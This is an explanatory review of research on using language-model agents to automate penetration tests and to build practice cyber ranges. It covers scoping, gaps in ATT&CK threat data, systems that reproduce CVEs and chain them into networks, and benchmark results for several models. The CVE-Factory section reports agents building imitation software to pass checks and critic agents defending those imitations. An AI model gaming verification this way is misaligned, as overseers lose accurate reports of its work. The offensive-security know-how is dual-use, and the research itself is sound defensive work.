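# Automating penetration tests and the networks they run on with language model agents: what works, what people still do

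## What a penetration test involves and which parts agents are asked to do

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within agreed limits, that ends in a report of the system's weaknesses. Organisations pay specialists for these tests so they can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which sets standards for tests on government systems and critical infrastructure, compares a test to a visit to the doctor that catches high blood pressure before it does harm.

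Penetration testing is slow and expensive, and it needs people with unusual skills. Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate parts of it with large language models, which are neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write prose and code. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found two papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

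### One engagement from start to finish

Brackwell is a fictional kitchen equipment wholesaler with 300 employees. It has a website where restaurants place orders, an office network for sales and accounts, and a warehouse with computer-controlled conveyor belts. Its directors hire a testing firm to find out whether an outsider could reach the payroll records.

The engagement starts with permission, because the same acts would be a crime without it. Brackwell and the firm meet to agree the scope, which is the set of systems and actions the authorisation covers. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the customer to send both the people who own the business risk and technical staff who know the boundaries of its systems. Brackwell puts the website and the office network in scope and leaves out the warehouse controls, because a stopped conveyor would hold up every delivery. For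 a system that is off limits, NCSC has testers compare its software versions with known weaknesses instead of attacking it. The two sides also agree the hours, the tools, how to handle personal data and who to call if something breaks. They record all this in a written agreement, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the "rules of engagement" in its *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008).

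The next step is reconnaissance. Working from outside, the testers collect what public records reveal about Brackwell, then find out which of its machines can be reached from the internet and what software each one runs. NIST explains that testers normally work from outside before inside so that they do not pick up knowledge a real attacker would lack. The resulting inventory of Brackwell's machines has eleven entries, including an old file-transfer server that is not on any list the company supplied. The testers stop and telephone to ask whether the server is in scope, and are told that it is.

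Testers then use the inventory to look for weaknesses. Many are listed in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, where each entry is called a CVE. An out-of-date program often matches several. Other weaknesses, such as a password that three departments share, are not in any catalogue. This stage produces a list of possible weaknesses. Automated scanners could already produce such lists when NIST issued its guide in 2008. NCSC allows scanners but does not accept a test that relies heavily on them without enough interpretation, because customers depend on the testers to interpret the results.

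The testers confirm one candidate weakness, on the file-transfer server, by using it to take control of the machine. This gives them a foothold, which is the first machine or account an attacker controls inside a network.

The server holds nothing of interest except the login of a backup program. That login opens a machine in the accounts department, which has access to payroll. Testers call gaining higher rights "privilege escalation" and moving from machine to machine "lateral movement". The stage produces an attack chain, a series of compromises in which each makes the next possible. No single link would look alarming on a scanner's list. End-to-end success means reaching the final objective of the test, in this case the payroll records. A tester who got stuck at the accounts machine would have completed most of the stages without achieving it.

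Whether anyone at Brackwell notices the attack depends partly on whether the directors ordered an overt or a covert test. In an overt test, the IT staff know about the attack and can help limit its effects. In a covert test, only senior management knows, and the test also measures how the staff react. An active defender is a person or program that watches the network during the attack and responds.

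The testers keep a log and one payroll screenshot, with the name masked, as evidence and take no other records. They then delete the accounts and files they created and tell Brackwell to verify that nothing remains. The report opens with a summary that a director can follow, restates the scope and dates, and lists each weakness with the machines it affects, a severity rating and a remedy. NCSC has testers rate each weakness by both its technical severity and the harm it could do to the customer, so the same weakness may rate low on a machine that prints labels and high on one that holds salaries. A named team leader is responsible for the whole engagement and signs the report.

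### Practice networks and what goes into them

A penetration test can interrupt the systems it touches, and NIST suggests testing duplicates as one way to reduce the risk. Researchers who study automated attackers also want to run the same attack many times from an identical starting point, and it helps them to know in advance what there is to find. So they use a cyber range, an isolated network for practising or measuring attacks and defences. A range can combine real hardware with virtual machines, and according to NIST's *Cyber Ranges* it can also include simulated internet traffic, web pages and email.

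A capture-the-flag task is much smaller. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and participants score by finding it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the practice networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) said these tasks are attractive because a computer can mark the answer by comparing two strings. Ghanem also pointed out that solutions to public tasks circulate online, and that the typical task has only a handful of Linux machines that can all see one another, few false trails and no one watching. The tasks also leave out the patient searching through useless machines that makes up much of a real intrusion, because it would be too dull in a game.

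A range that resembles Brackwell needs machines with the right operating systems and connections, including the firewalls that separate the warehouse from the office. Software versions matter, since a weakness in one release is often gone from the next. The range also needs user accounts with believable rights, and passwords stored where a careless employee would leave them. It must have a weakness, and the builder can either plant one or rely on flaws in the installed software. The network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has no planted way in. The range should also include ordinary systems unrelated to the attack, because an attacker has an easier job with three machines, all of them relevant, than with three hundred.

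These parts also have to agree with one another. Ghanem gave the example of a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Software that builds ranges from a stock of attack steps has trouble making the parts fit together this way. People who could do it by hand are scarce, and Ghanem thinks this is because most are busy defending real networks.

The last step is to check that the attack is possible. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) describes how a network that a language model has described convincingly can fail when built with real software, because a program is unavailable, two versions are incompatible, a setting is invalid, or nothing on the network supports the stated objective. The system therefore builds the network and inspects it while it runs. It looks for missing machines, stopped services and absent files, and tests that the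 firewalls allow permitted traffic and block forbidden traffic. If a firewall fails to block forbidden traffic, an attacker may be able to reach the objective directly, without completing the intended chain of steps that the test is meant to measure.

### Threat reports and scripted tools

Brackwell's testers chose their own route, but another customer might ask how it would fare against a particular criminal group. Testers can answer that with adversary emulation, which means re-enacting a known attacker's behaviour to test defences. They draw on threat reports, in which security companies and governments describe how a real attacker or campaign operated. Much of this work relies on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques used by real attackers, maintained by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. ATT&CK gives each technique a standard name, so two reports that describe the same technique in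 different words can refer to the same entry.

Software could re-enact attacks well before language models could help. Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022) noted in *CALDERA* that many earlier tools could only replay fixed sequences. Caldera, the MITRE tool they describe, is more flexible. People write each attack action in advance, with the conditions it needs and a rule for reading its output. A user picks actions that resemble those of a known attacker, and a planner works through them, either in a fixed order of priority or in stages. The planner uses facts found along the way, such as a username, in later actions. The library had nearly a thousand actions in 2022 and more than 1,700 by the time of *Bounty Hunter* (2025), a paper on a newer emulation method.

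Planning was Caldera's weak point. Earlier versions reasoned backwards from a goal, which required a formal statement of what each action needs and changes. New actions were added faster than anyone could write these statements, so the developers fell back on simpler planners. Alford and colleagues conceded that such a planner would be easy to fool. If it were given fake passwords, it would try every one in turn, which a human attacker would not do.

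Range building has also been only partly automated. In *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (2020), an expert describes a network in a formal language, and software checks the description and creates the machines. The expert still has to design the network, and realistic background traffic was left for later work. Another program, SecGen, randomly varies its vulnerable machines within constraints that people wrote by hand. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) criticizes VSDL and half a dozen comparable systems for requiring someone to design each scenario individually. In training exercises, instructors also script the attack stories themselves and struggle to keep them up to date with new threats, according to Garg, Boualouache and colleagues in *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and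 Execution*.

In both lines of work, the machine acted on knowledge that people supplied. Language models are interesting here because they already contain some of that knowledge.

### From assistant to agent

The first systems advised human testers. PentestGPT could reason about strategy and keep track of a test across its phases, but it handled only text, so a human operator typed the commands and reported what happened. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results to decide its next step. At Brackwell, an assistant would suggest to a tester that the file-transfer server looked old, whereas an agent would examine the server directly and use the response to choose what to try next.

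Many arrangements fall between the two. Ghanem described sessions at AISI in which an agent acts on its own and an expert gives it hints between steps, to find out how close it is to solving a task. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers and found that researchers use the word "agent" for anything from one model with a few tools to a team of models with separate planners and critics. The word alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a person did.

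The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits, and it can make a large difference to the result. Acosta and colleagues gave 50 written requests for practice networks to a frontier model working directly. At best, it produced 41 definitions that would build, even with extensive guidance. Inside ScenarioForge, which restricts a model to parts that exist, the frontier model and a smaller open-weight one both produced working definitions for all 50. Because both models succeeded on every request, the comparison cannot rank them, but it does show how much the framework contributed.

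Brackwell's testers telephoned when they found an unlisted server. An agent will do the equivalent only if someone has built the harness or trained the model to make it do so, which is another reason the limits in a harness matter. Nie and colleagues concluded that the field has produced agents that can act but "not yet agents whose authority is bounded or whose behavior is auditable".

### Three jobs and four questions

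Researchers have asked agents to do three jobs. The first is to build a working practice network from a description or from public data about vulnerabilities and attacks. The second is to plan the attack by reading a threat report and producing an ordered set of steps that would work on a given network. The third is to run the test, which covers the stages of the Brackwell engagement from reconnaissance onwards, although few experiments include all of them. The jobs depend on one another, because testing a plan requires a network on which some attack is feasible.

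Published results in this field are hard to compare, because "the agent succeeded" can describe very different divisions of labour. Four questions help to separate them:

- What went in ready-made? The researchers may have supplied the vulnerable software, a working attack, a foothold or a map of the network.
- What did the agents do? This means the decisions and actions that came from the model, as opposed to the harness or a person.
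- Who checked the result? It could be an expert, a program that inspects the network, or only the agent's own account of what it achieved.
- What was left out? A capture-the-flag task has no scoping meeting, no clean-up and no report for the customer, and AISI's ranges at the time of Ghanem's talk began after the attacker had already got in.

ScenarioForge, for example, builds environments from 294 ready-made packages of vulnerable software in Vulhub, a public collection, and 85 further components that language models helped to write. Language models also propose the layout and the order of the challenges, and conventional software then selects the parts and assembles the network. ScenarioForge's own program checks the finished networks, and all 226 passed. Those networks contain 867 challenge steps, 457 of which rely on a real software vulnerability. For these, the program confirms that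 the vulnerable service is running with everything an attack would need, but it leaves the attack itself to a human participant or a separate tool.

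## AutoSUT: how much of a target network can be read from public threat data

ScenarioForge builds a network to suit a written request. Re-enacting a real attack is harder, because the network should resemble the one the attackers broke into. Brackwell's testers can imitate a criminal group on Brackwell's own systems, but a researcher who has only the threat data must build a copy of the victim's network. To do that, the researcher needs to know which operating systems the victim ran, which programs and versions were installed, how the machines were connected and what weakness let the attackers in.

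*AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) measured how much of this information ATT&CK supplies. SUT stands for "system under test", meaning the target environment. The "environment semantics gap" is the paper's term for the information a builder needs for a working target but cannot derive from ATT&CK's structured fields. Structured fields are labelled slots, such as a list of operating systems, that a program can read directly, unlike prose. AutoSUT applies fixed rules and contains no language model, so its results show what an automated range builder has to work with before a model adds anything.

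Besides techniques, ATT&CK has entries for attacker groups, their campaigns (individual operations) and the software they used, with links between them. The study used the enterprise part of version 18.1, which has 691 active techniques, 52 campaigns, 172 groups and 784 software entries. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 has been current since October 2026 and has 706 techniques and 57 campaigns, so the exact percentages may have shifted.

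### Platforms, software and vulnerabilities

All 691 ATT&CK techniques list at least one platform, such as Windows or Linux, but the more detailed field for system requirements is always empty, so a program has nowhere to look up those requirements. MITRE's *STIX Schema Changelog* (2025) shows that MITRE dropped support for the field in October 2025, about four months before the researchers extracted their data, so the blanks don't necessarily reflect neglect by ATT&CK's curators.

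A technique's platform list covers every system on which the technique could work, far more than one victim had. For campaigns, the researchers therefore inferred the platform from the attackers' software, since malware that runs only on Windows implies a Windows victim. This identified possible platforms for 47 of the 52 campaigns. It narrowed 22 of them to a single family of operating systems, but left 20 that could have involved Windows, Linux or macOS. Adding the techniques' own lists would have filled in the five missing campaigns, but only one campaign would still have been narrowed to a single family.

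Software evidence is common but vague. ATT&CK links 47 campaigns to at least one program, but 97.6% of software entries have neither a version number nor a standard product identifier that would let an installer find the exact product. Searching the free-text descriptions raised the share with a version only from 2.4% to 3.2%. The entries describe programs the attackers ran (693 pieces of malware and 91 tools), so exact versions would help to rebuild the attackers' side but would only hint at what the victim had installed.

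A CVE is more direct evidence about the victim, because it identifies a flaw in a particular product. Only five campaigns (9.6%) have one. Two list it in structured fields, and the other three mention it only in the text. Some of the others may have no CVE to record, since attackers who get in with a stolen password don't need a catalogued vulnerability. The study does not separate these campaigns from those where a CVE was used but not recorded.

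The best-documented case is the ToolShell attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, for which ATT&CK lists four CVEs, linked software and a platform. Someone building the target network would still have to choose the exact product version, the network layout and which machines trust one another.

Of eight pairings of a campaign with a CVE, the researchers could automatically locate an installable public package for only one, ShadowRay, and they needed data from outside ATT&CK to do it. ShadowRay targeted Ray, an open-source framework for distributed computing. It has a CVE but no linked software, so it cannot serve as a basis for a target under AutoSUT's rules. The other seven pairings involved Windows components, network appliances or enterprise servers, which someone would have to reconstruct product by product.

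### Containers or full virtual machines

A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer it runs on. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. Containers use fewer resources and start faster, and some range builders, such as RangeFactory, rely on them. AutoSUT sorts every technique by the least equipment that would reproduce it faithfully.

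| Least equipment needed | When AutoSUT assigns it | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The technique lists only Linux or containers as platforms, and nothing suggests that it touches the kernel, the startup process or a central login service | 19 (2.7%) |
| Virtual machine | The technique appears to need the kernel, the startup process or high privileges (61), or no rule applies (465) | 526 (76.1%) |
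| Wider infrastructure | The technique depends on a central login service, a cloud service or movement between machines | 146 (21.1%) |

Explicit rules decided only 32.7% of the techniques, so the 2.7% figure does not mean that the rest cannot run in containers. The 465 undecided techniques went to virtual machines by default, because the researchers would rather overstate the equipment needed than promise that a container would be enough. The share needing more than a container would be 29.9% if every undecided technique worked in one, and 97.2% if none did. Barbieri and colleagues write that techniques needing more than a container are the majority under every setting, but their own lower figure of 29.9% contradicts this.

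The researchers also point out that 91.6% of the techniques decided by explicit rules need more than a container. This is weak evidence about the undecided techniques, since most of the rules test for signs that a container is not enough. The container rule is also strict. It excludes any technique that works on both Windows and Linux, even if the Linux version would run in a container. The researchers sampled 36 techniques for manual inspection but give no accuracy figure. The 2.7% is best read as the share of techniques that ATT&CK's data can place in containers with confidence, and the true share could be far higher.

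### Several networks fit the same record

To find out whether the details missing from the threat data matter, Barbieri and colleagues divided each target environment into a fixed part, which the data supports, and a free part, which someone has to choose. They computed a fingerprint of the fixed part, a short code that changes if any fixed element changes. A program then altered only free elements and rejected any version with a different fingerprint, so every version it kept fit the threat data as well as the original.

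In one trial, an attacker moved between three Linux machines through a remote-login service. The researchers ran the attack once with the usual login program and once with a structurally different one. In another trial, they swapped the web server Apache for Nginx, which has a separate codebase. Every step of each attack worked in both versions. A further trial, on a web server with a known vulnerability, changed only a decoy, a much smaller difference.

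These were small environments built for the trials. The researchers also examined a recorded campaign, APT41 DUST, but the data supported only one fact about the environment, which was that it used a Linux platform. They could describe several compatible networks but did not run the attack on any of them, because the campaign's techniques were oriented towards Windows. The trials therefore show that more than one environment can fit the same data, but not how many fit a typical campaign or how much they differ.

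In a tally of 20 campaign environments, ATT&CK's data supported 34 of 139 elements (24.5%), AutoSUT filled in 23 from partial hints, and people supplied the remaining 82 (59.0%). All the platforms came from the data, while people supplied every network layout and planted file. Threat data can rule out many networks but gives no reason to choose one of the remaining candidates over another, so the person or model building the range has to invent the rest.

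Such inventions can change the result of a test. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, held a scripted ransomware attack constant and varied only the format of the logs that two simple defending programs read. Both programs detected all five malicious steps in all three formats. But in the one format that puts a process and its network connection in separate rows, one program identified the source of only three steps, while the other joined the rows and identified all five. ATT&CK does not record which log format a victim used, and a builder who chose either of the other formats would have judged the two defenders equally good. The experiment had only eleven events and no live network, but every range builder has to choose a log format.

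### Missing steps as well as missing machines

The same research group found a similar shortage of information about attack procedures. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX* (Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues, 2025) compares what ATT&CK records about an attack with what someone would need to carry it out. ATT&CK records which techniques the attackers used, but it has no structured record of the order of the steps, the exact values to use, the privileges each step requires or how to tell whether a step has worked. This is the "procedural semantics gap" of the title. Also, only 43.0% of techniques appear in any campaign.

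Ferraz and colleagues found no distinct families or standard patterns among real campaigns, so a builder has no standard pattern from which to borrow the missing order. When the researchers arranged each campaign's techniques by the usual stages of an attack, the sequences that campaigns shared were about as long as those in randomised campaigns. Much of the apparent similarity came from a few widely used techniques.

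Ferraz and colleagues also had language models write the procedures. Of 101 techniques across eight campaigns, 38 ran without an analyst's help. Most failures came from small errors in configuration or parameters, and many more procedures ran after people corrected them. The researchers conclude that the models captured the purpose of each technique and mainly lacked specific details. This is plausible, but the test measured only whether a procedure ran in a laboratory prepared for these campaigns, not whether it matched what the attackers had done. They acknowledge that different analysts could write different working versions of the same campaign.

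Assumptions also accumulate as an attack spreads across machines. For the Soft Cell campaign, the researchers had to decide each machine's role, how traffic passed between the machines and where the attackers gained higher privileges, with each decision limiting the later ones.

In *AutoSUT*, Barbieri and colleagues use the two gaps to sort claims about re-enactment. Data can support a test of attack planning when only the procedures are complete, or a reconstruction of the target when only the environment is complete. If both are incomplete, the result is "a CTI-inspired scenario rather than a CTI-derived replay" (CTI is cyber threat intelligence). The two studies suggest that every campaign in the catalogue belongs in this last group.

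### Recovering the original or inventing a plausible one

A language model may be able to recover missing details that are published elsewhere. Some are in the original threat reports but not in ATT&CK's structured fields. AutoSUT did not examine those reports, so a model that reads them could recover versions and settings that the study counts as missing. Other details are in public databases, as with the package for ShadowRay. But victims seldom publish their network layouts, account names or internal documents, so a model asked for these would usually have to make them up.

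Even when a threat report includes a detail, a language model may not reproduce it correctly. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tested language models on the work of threat analysts, found that they left out important content and sometimes got technical details wrong or invented them. A version number copied from a report looks the same as one the model guessed. Running the attack successfully doesn't show that the model's network matches the victim's, because the same attack can succeed in several different environments. Researchers would have to compare the model's network with records of the real one, and none of these studies did so.

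Software checks have the same limitation. ScenarioForge's checks establish that a network runs and matches the request. In a trial of 100 networks specified by language models, six passed only after Acosta and colleagues replaced some components with others already known to work on the same equipment. That repair is sensible for a training exercise, but in a re-enactment of a particular break-in it could remove the program the attackers exploited.

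An operator can reduce the guessing by describing the target. The system in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (2026) takes a written specification of the environment along with the threat report. The model then works with real addresses and services, but only because a person has described the environment.

Brackwell is an invented network, but it is realistic in the sense that such an organisation could exist. That is enough for training staff or comparing two agents on the same range, but not for concluding that an agent could have broken into the original victim or that a defence would have stopped the original attackers. Claims about a specific group need similar care. AutoSUT found that 9.3% of groups had software profiles nearly identical to another group's, mostly because ATT&CK links those groups to little or no software. This overlap disappeared among groups with at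 least two linked programs, but even a distinctive set of attack tools leaves most of the victim's network undetermined.

Barbieri and colleagues recommend that builders label which parts of an environment come from the threat data and which they chose themselves. Another team could then change the chosen parts and see whether an agent's success depended on them.

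## CVE-GENIE and RangeFactory: building vulnerable systems and joining them into networks

Even when threat data include a CVE, building a machine with that vulnerability takes a lot of work. A typical CVE entry has a short description, the affected versions and a few links. Its main purpose is to tell administrators what to update, so it rarely includes instructions for installing the old version and often omits how to trigger the flaw. In one earlier project, 43 security analysts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux vulnerabilities, or about ten hours per vulnerability.

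*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a multi-agent system that reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

### Rebuilding one vulnerable program

CVE-GENIE first downloads the source code of the vulnerable version, along with the fix and any published advisory, and a model condenses this material into notes. One agent then reads the code to work out which services the program needs and what a finished installation should look like, and another installs the program. The next agent writes and runs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A final agent writes a checking program that runs the exploit and releases a known string only if the attack had its intended effect. For a CVE that let outsiders delete other people's data without logging in, the checking program added a record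 to the database, ran the exploit and checked whether the record was gone.

Other models act as critics, reading the logs of the installation, the exploit and the check, and can send the work back for correction. On 15 CVEs that the full system reproduced reliably, removing the critics reduced the number reproduced to eight, and removing all feedback reduced it to five. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none. The comparison favours the full system because the researchers chose CVEs it could already reproduce, but the single agent's failure on all 15 is still striking.

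The main test used 841 CVEs with public source code, all published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. CVE-GENIE had up to three attempts at each CVE and reproduced 428, of which more than half (231) had no published exploit.

Success depended on the kind of software. CVE-GENIE reproduced 163 of 224 CVEs in libraries and frameworks, which an agent can often install with one standard command, but only 171 of 383 in web applications, 6 of 34 in desktop programs and 1 of 13 in blockchain software. Its agents could only type commands, so they could not trigger flaws that require using a graphical interface. They also could not use instructions published as images or video.

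*FORGE* (2026), a paper on a related system, attributes 198 of CVE-GENIE's failures to the limits of 45 minutes and $5 per CVE, 110 to setup and 52 to other technical errors. Most of the 198 hit the cost limit, and in about 41% of those cases the agents were still trying to build the software. The agents could not build any of the CVEs in the forum software Discourse, because Discourse's installation file only links to outside documentation that they could not open.

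Installation also depends on chance. Ullah and colleagues describe a run that failed because an agent had changed a system setting, and a fresh attempt then succeeded. The later stages were more predictable once the software was running.

A newer system has the same bottleneck. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TAILOR, which handles web applications separately because many of their flaws appear only after someone has created accounts or data. TAILOR reproduced 112 of 200 CVEs, including 34 of 79 that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. Of its 88 failures, 52 happened while it was building the environment. It runs only on Linux, so it cannot reproduce Windows-specific flaws.

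### When an agent builds a stand-in

An agent that cannot install the real program may write a small imitation with the same flaw and attack that instead. Ullah and colleagues saw this often enough to focus on it. They scored the candidate models' work by hand, listed the recurring mistakes and added them to the critics' instructions. The critics could spot an imitation, but their feedback rarely led to a real installation, even after five rounds.

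*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is. Its system also uses a team of agents to rebuild CVEs, and takes 48 minutes on average for work that experts say takes them five to 24 hours. The agent that builds the environment cannot see the tests, which makes it harder to build something that merely passes them. The system reported success on 499 of 554 recent CVEs, but people checked all 499 and rejected 187, including 94 that used imitation software. In 42 of those 94 cases the real program was unavailable, for example because its owner had deleted it or charged for it.

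That leaves 312 verified successes, or 56% of the original 554. The paper reports a rate of 66.2%, which excludes cases classed as impossible to reproduce. That rate matches 312 out of 471, so the excluded cases appear to include 35 that failed because of the researchers' own script for reading test results.

The agents' notes show how imitations went undetected. In one case, the agent that gathered information decided to imitate the software, giving the reason "source program too complex", and the later agents accepted its decision. The agent meant to catch imitations sometimes defended them, arguing that the real project would be very difficult to build. Luo and colleagues later wrote stricter instructions telling a judging model to ignore such arguments, and its verdicts then agreed with those of human reviewers on 500 CVEs.

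CVE-Factory succeeded on 90.3% of 31 CVEs from CVE-GENIE's collection, while CVE-GENIE succeeded on 48.4%. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater freedom they give their agents, though newer models may account for part of it.

Imitations are even more common when the targets are harder. *ReproBench* (2026) gives agents only a CVE identifier and includes flaws in firmware, the software built into devices. Agents resorted to a simulated vulnerability in 45.3% of runs, and only 5.3% of CVE-model pairs ended in a real reproduction.

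Even an attack on the real program may not exercise the right flaw. One way to check is to repeat the attack on the repaired version, where it should fail. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) did this for 30 cases, mostly from a benchmark unrelated to CVE-GENIE, and 20 still signalled success. One script crashed the encryption library OpenSSL by misusing it in a way that crashes any version. CVE-Factory makes a similar comparison by requiring its test to detect the flaw before the fix but not after. An imitation of the program can also pass that test if an agent writes both the flaw and the fix, so someone also has to check where the software came from.

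### From a description to a network

*ARCER* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCeR, a system that lets an instructor describe a network of several machines in ordinary language. A language model looks up the relevant documentation and writes a configuration file for CyRIS, an existing program that creates the machines. A checker returns any syntax errors for the model to correct. If the instructor agrees, ARCeR deploys the range.

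Experts wrote 20 descriptions of increasing difficulty, and ARCeR completed 18 within three attempts, four of them on the first. The checker only looks at syntax, so the experts also compared the results with the requests. They found mistakes in five of the 18. Two involved important features, such as a simulated attack, and three were minor, such as a wrong username. So 13 of the 20 matched the request. People had also cut the documentation to 28 relevant pages.

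A wrong username hardly matters in a general exercise, but it can ruin an attack that depends on that account. ARCeR can't detect this kind of error because it never tries an attack. CVE-GENIE tries attacks, but only on one program at a time. To build a network with an attack route through it, a system has to both set up the network and test attacks on it. It cannot assume that an attacker can exploit machines in sequence just because each one is vulnerable on its own.

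### Why two vulnerable machines may not form a chain

Suppose Brackwell, the fictional wholesaler, has two machines with known flaws. The flaw in its ordering website lets anyone on the internet read files on the web server. The flaw in its stock database gives control of the database server to anyone who can connect to it. A tester could demonstrate either flaw in a laboratory. At Brackwell, though, only the web server can connect to the database, and reading the web server's files does not let an attacker send anything from it, so the attacker cannot reach the database to exploit the second flaw.

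Now suppose the website's flaw is more serious and lets the attacker run programs on the web server. In theory, the attacker can now chain the two flaws. But the known attack on the database makes the database server open a connection back to the attacker, and Brackwell's firewall blocks connections out of the office network. The attack worked in the laboratory because no firewall blocked that connection. Another version might work at Brackwell, but someone would have to test it there to find out.

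In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first problem a capability dependency: one attack must give the attacker whatever ability the next one requires. They call the second a runtime dependency, a practical condition that the attack needs in its new surroundings. Software can compare abilities and check some practical conditions before building anything, but other conditions only show up when all the machines are running together.

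### How RangeFactory joins systems

RangeFactory assembles existing vulnerable systems into networks, each with a route from the outside to a final target. It does this in three stages.

RangeFactory first examines each system separately. An agent uses published material about the flaw to attack the system until an independent check confirms that it has reached a hidden objective. Another agent then tests what the attacker can do from there, such as whether they can run programs or contact other machines. RangeFactory records only the abilities that a test has confirmed, with notes on how the attack worked, and can reuse this record in any number of networks.

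The next stage combines the vulnerable systems into networks. An agent uses public descriptions of company networks to produce templates with three layers, each with an empty slot for a vulnerable system. A program fills the slots in order and abandons a combination as soon as one system fails to provide what the next one needs. It also rejects combinations that clearly conflict with the template's network rules.

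In the last stage, RangeFactory builds each remaining network and checks that its machines and services are running. An agent then attempts the whole attack using the notes from the first stage, and a separate check tests whether it reached each hidden objective in order. If the attack fails, another agent examines the record of the attempt. The attacker gets guidance and another try if it seems to have made a mistake. If two systems turn out to be incompatible, RangeFactory drops the network and logs the conflict.

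The vulnerable systems came from Vulhub, the public collection that ScenarioForge also uses, and from CVE-Factory.

| Stage | Started with | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Characterise each system | 257 candidate systems | 239 usable systems (93.0%) |
| Combine systems | 23,789 proposed combinations | 1,840 candidate networks (7.7%) |
| Execute the whole attack | 1,840 candidate networks | 1,148 ranges (62.4%) |

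The 1,148 ranges contain 287 different attack chains, each built at four network sizes. The four versions of a chain differ only in the ordinary machines around it, so 287 is the better measure of variety. The 1,840 candidates were 460 chains at the same four sizes, so every chain either passed at all four or is missing from the final set. This is surprising because many attacks in this process fail on the first try.

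Building a candidate and making the first attempt took 16.2 minutes on average. Each accepted range took 26 minutes of machine time, including the time spent on rejected candidates but not the one-time work of characterising the systems.

### Networks that run and networks that can be attacked

Jiang and colleagues tracked 200 candidate networks to see whether the expensive last stage was necessary. The environment checks passed 190 of them, confirming that the machines were on, the services responded and the connections matched the plan. The agent completed the attack on 89 of these at the first attempt and on another 31 after guided retries, for a total of 120. A builder who stopped at the environment checks would have accepted the other 70 without evidence that anyone could complete the attack.

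The diagnosing agent attributed 77 of the 101 failed first attempts to mistakes in the attack, and the study identified conflicts between systems in the other 24. Retries succeeded for 31 of the 77, so about 46 of the 70 rejected networks may have a working route that the agent never found or followed correctly. The remaining 24 appear to have real conflicts like the one in Brackwell's firewall example.

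The guidance itself helped, since the agent completed only 14 of the same 77 failures when it was given 100 extra turns but no diagnosis. Keeping a record of past conflicts also saved work. Eight of the 24 conflicts reappeared in the next batch of networks when RangeFactory could look them up, compared with 21 when it could not.

In another comparison, passing the environment checks was a poor guide to whether the agent could complete the attack. The researchers filled the same templates in four ways, with 200 proposals for each. When they chose systems at random, 88.5% of the networks passed the environment checks, but the agent could complete the attack in only 4.0%. Matching systems by their written descriptions raised the attack completion rate to 13.5%, and matching them by confirmed abilities raised it to 43.5%. Adding the known practical requirements raised it to 60.0%, while the share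 passing the environment checks rose only to 95.0%.

Acosta and colleagues checked that ScenarioForge's vulnerable services were ready but did not attack them, so some of its chains could be impossible to complete despite its perfect score. RangeFactory's failure rate does not apply to these networks because they follow different rules.

A few accepted ranges contain an attack chain that works but does not quite represent the CVEs it is labeled with. In an independent audit of 150 accepted ranges, the flaw behaved like the original in 146 (97.3%), and the recorded requirements and abilities matched what happened in 142 (94.7%).

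RangeFactory also rejects some good networks. The agent that tested the candidates ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers gave 150 of the rejected networks to another model, Kimi-K3, with the same notes and time limit, and Kimi-K3 completed 12 (8.0%). If that rate held for all 692 rejected candidates, about 55 would be usable. Some of the other 138 in the sample may also have working routes that neither model found.

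### How four models performed

Jiang and colleagues turned the 1,148 ranges into a benchmark called RangeBench. They removed the attack notes and gave four models one attempt at each range under each condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. Each range has three vulnerable systems in a row, and an attacker can reach the second only from the first and the third only from the second.

The models were tested with three levels of information. At the lowest, they received the address of the first system and the final objective. The middle level added a map of the network, and the highest also named the services to attack, the CVE in each and any credentials required. The table gives percentages of attempts. Every column except the first shows the share that reached the final objective, and the columns for depth and network size use the highest level of information.

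| Model | Reached first system | Reached all three | With map but no target details | With address and objective only | Smallest network (about 7 machines) | Largest network (about 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 60.8 | 50.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 46.1 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 36.2 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 40.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3 | 23.5 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 29.0 | 19.2 |

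Kimi-K3 took control of the first system in 73.8% of attempts, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. In about 87% of the attempts where it took control of one system, it also took control of the next (64.2 / 73.8 = 87.0% and 55.7 / 64.2 = 86.8%). If the same rate continued, a ten-step chain would succeed about 21% of the time, although RangeBench has no chains that long.

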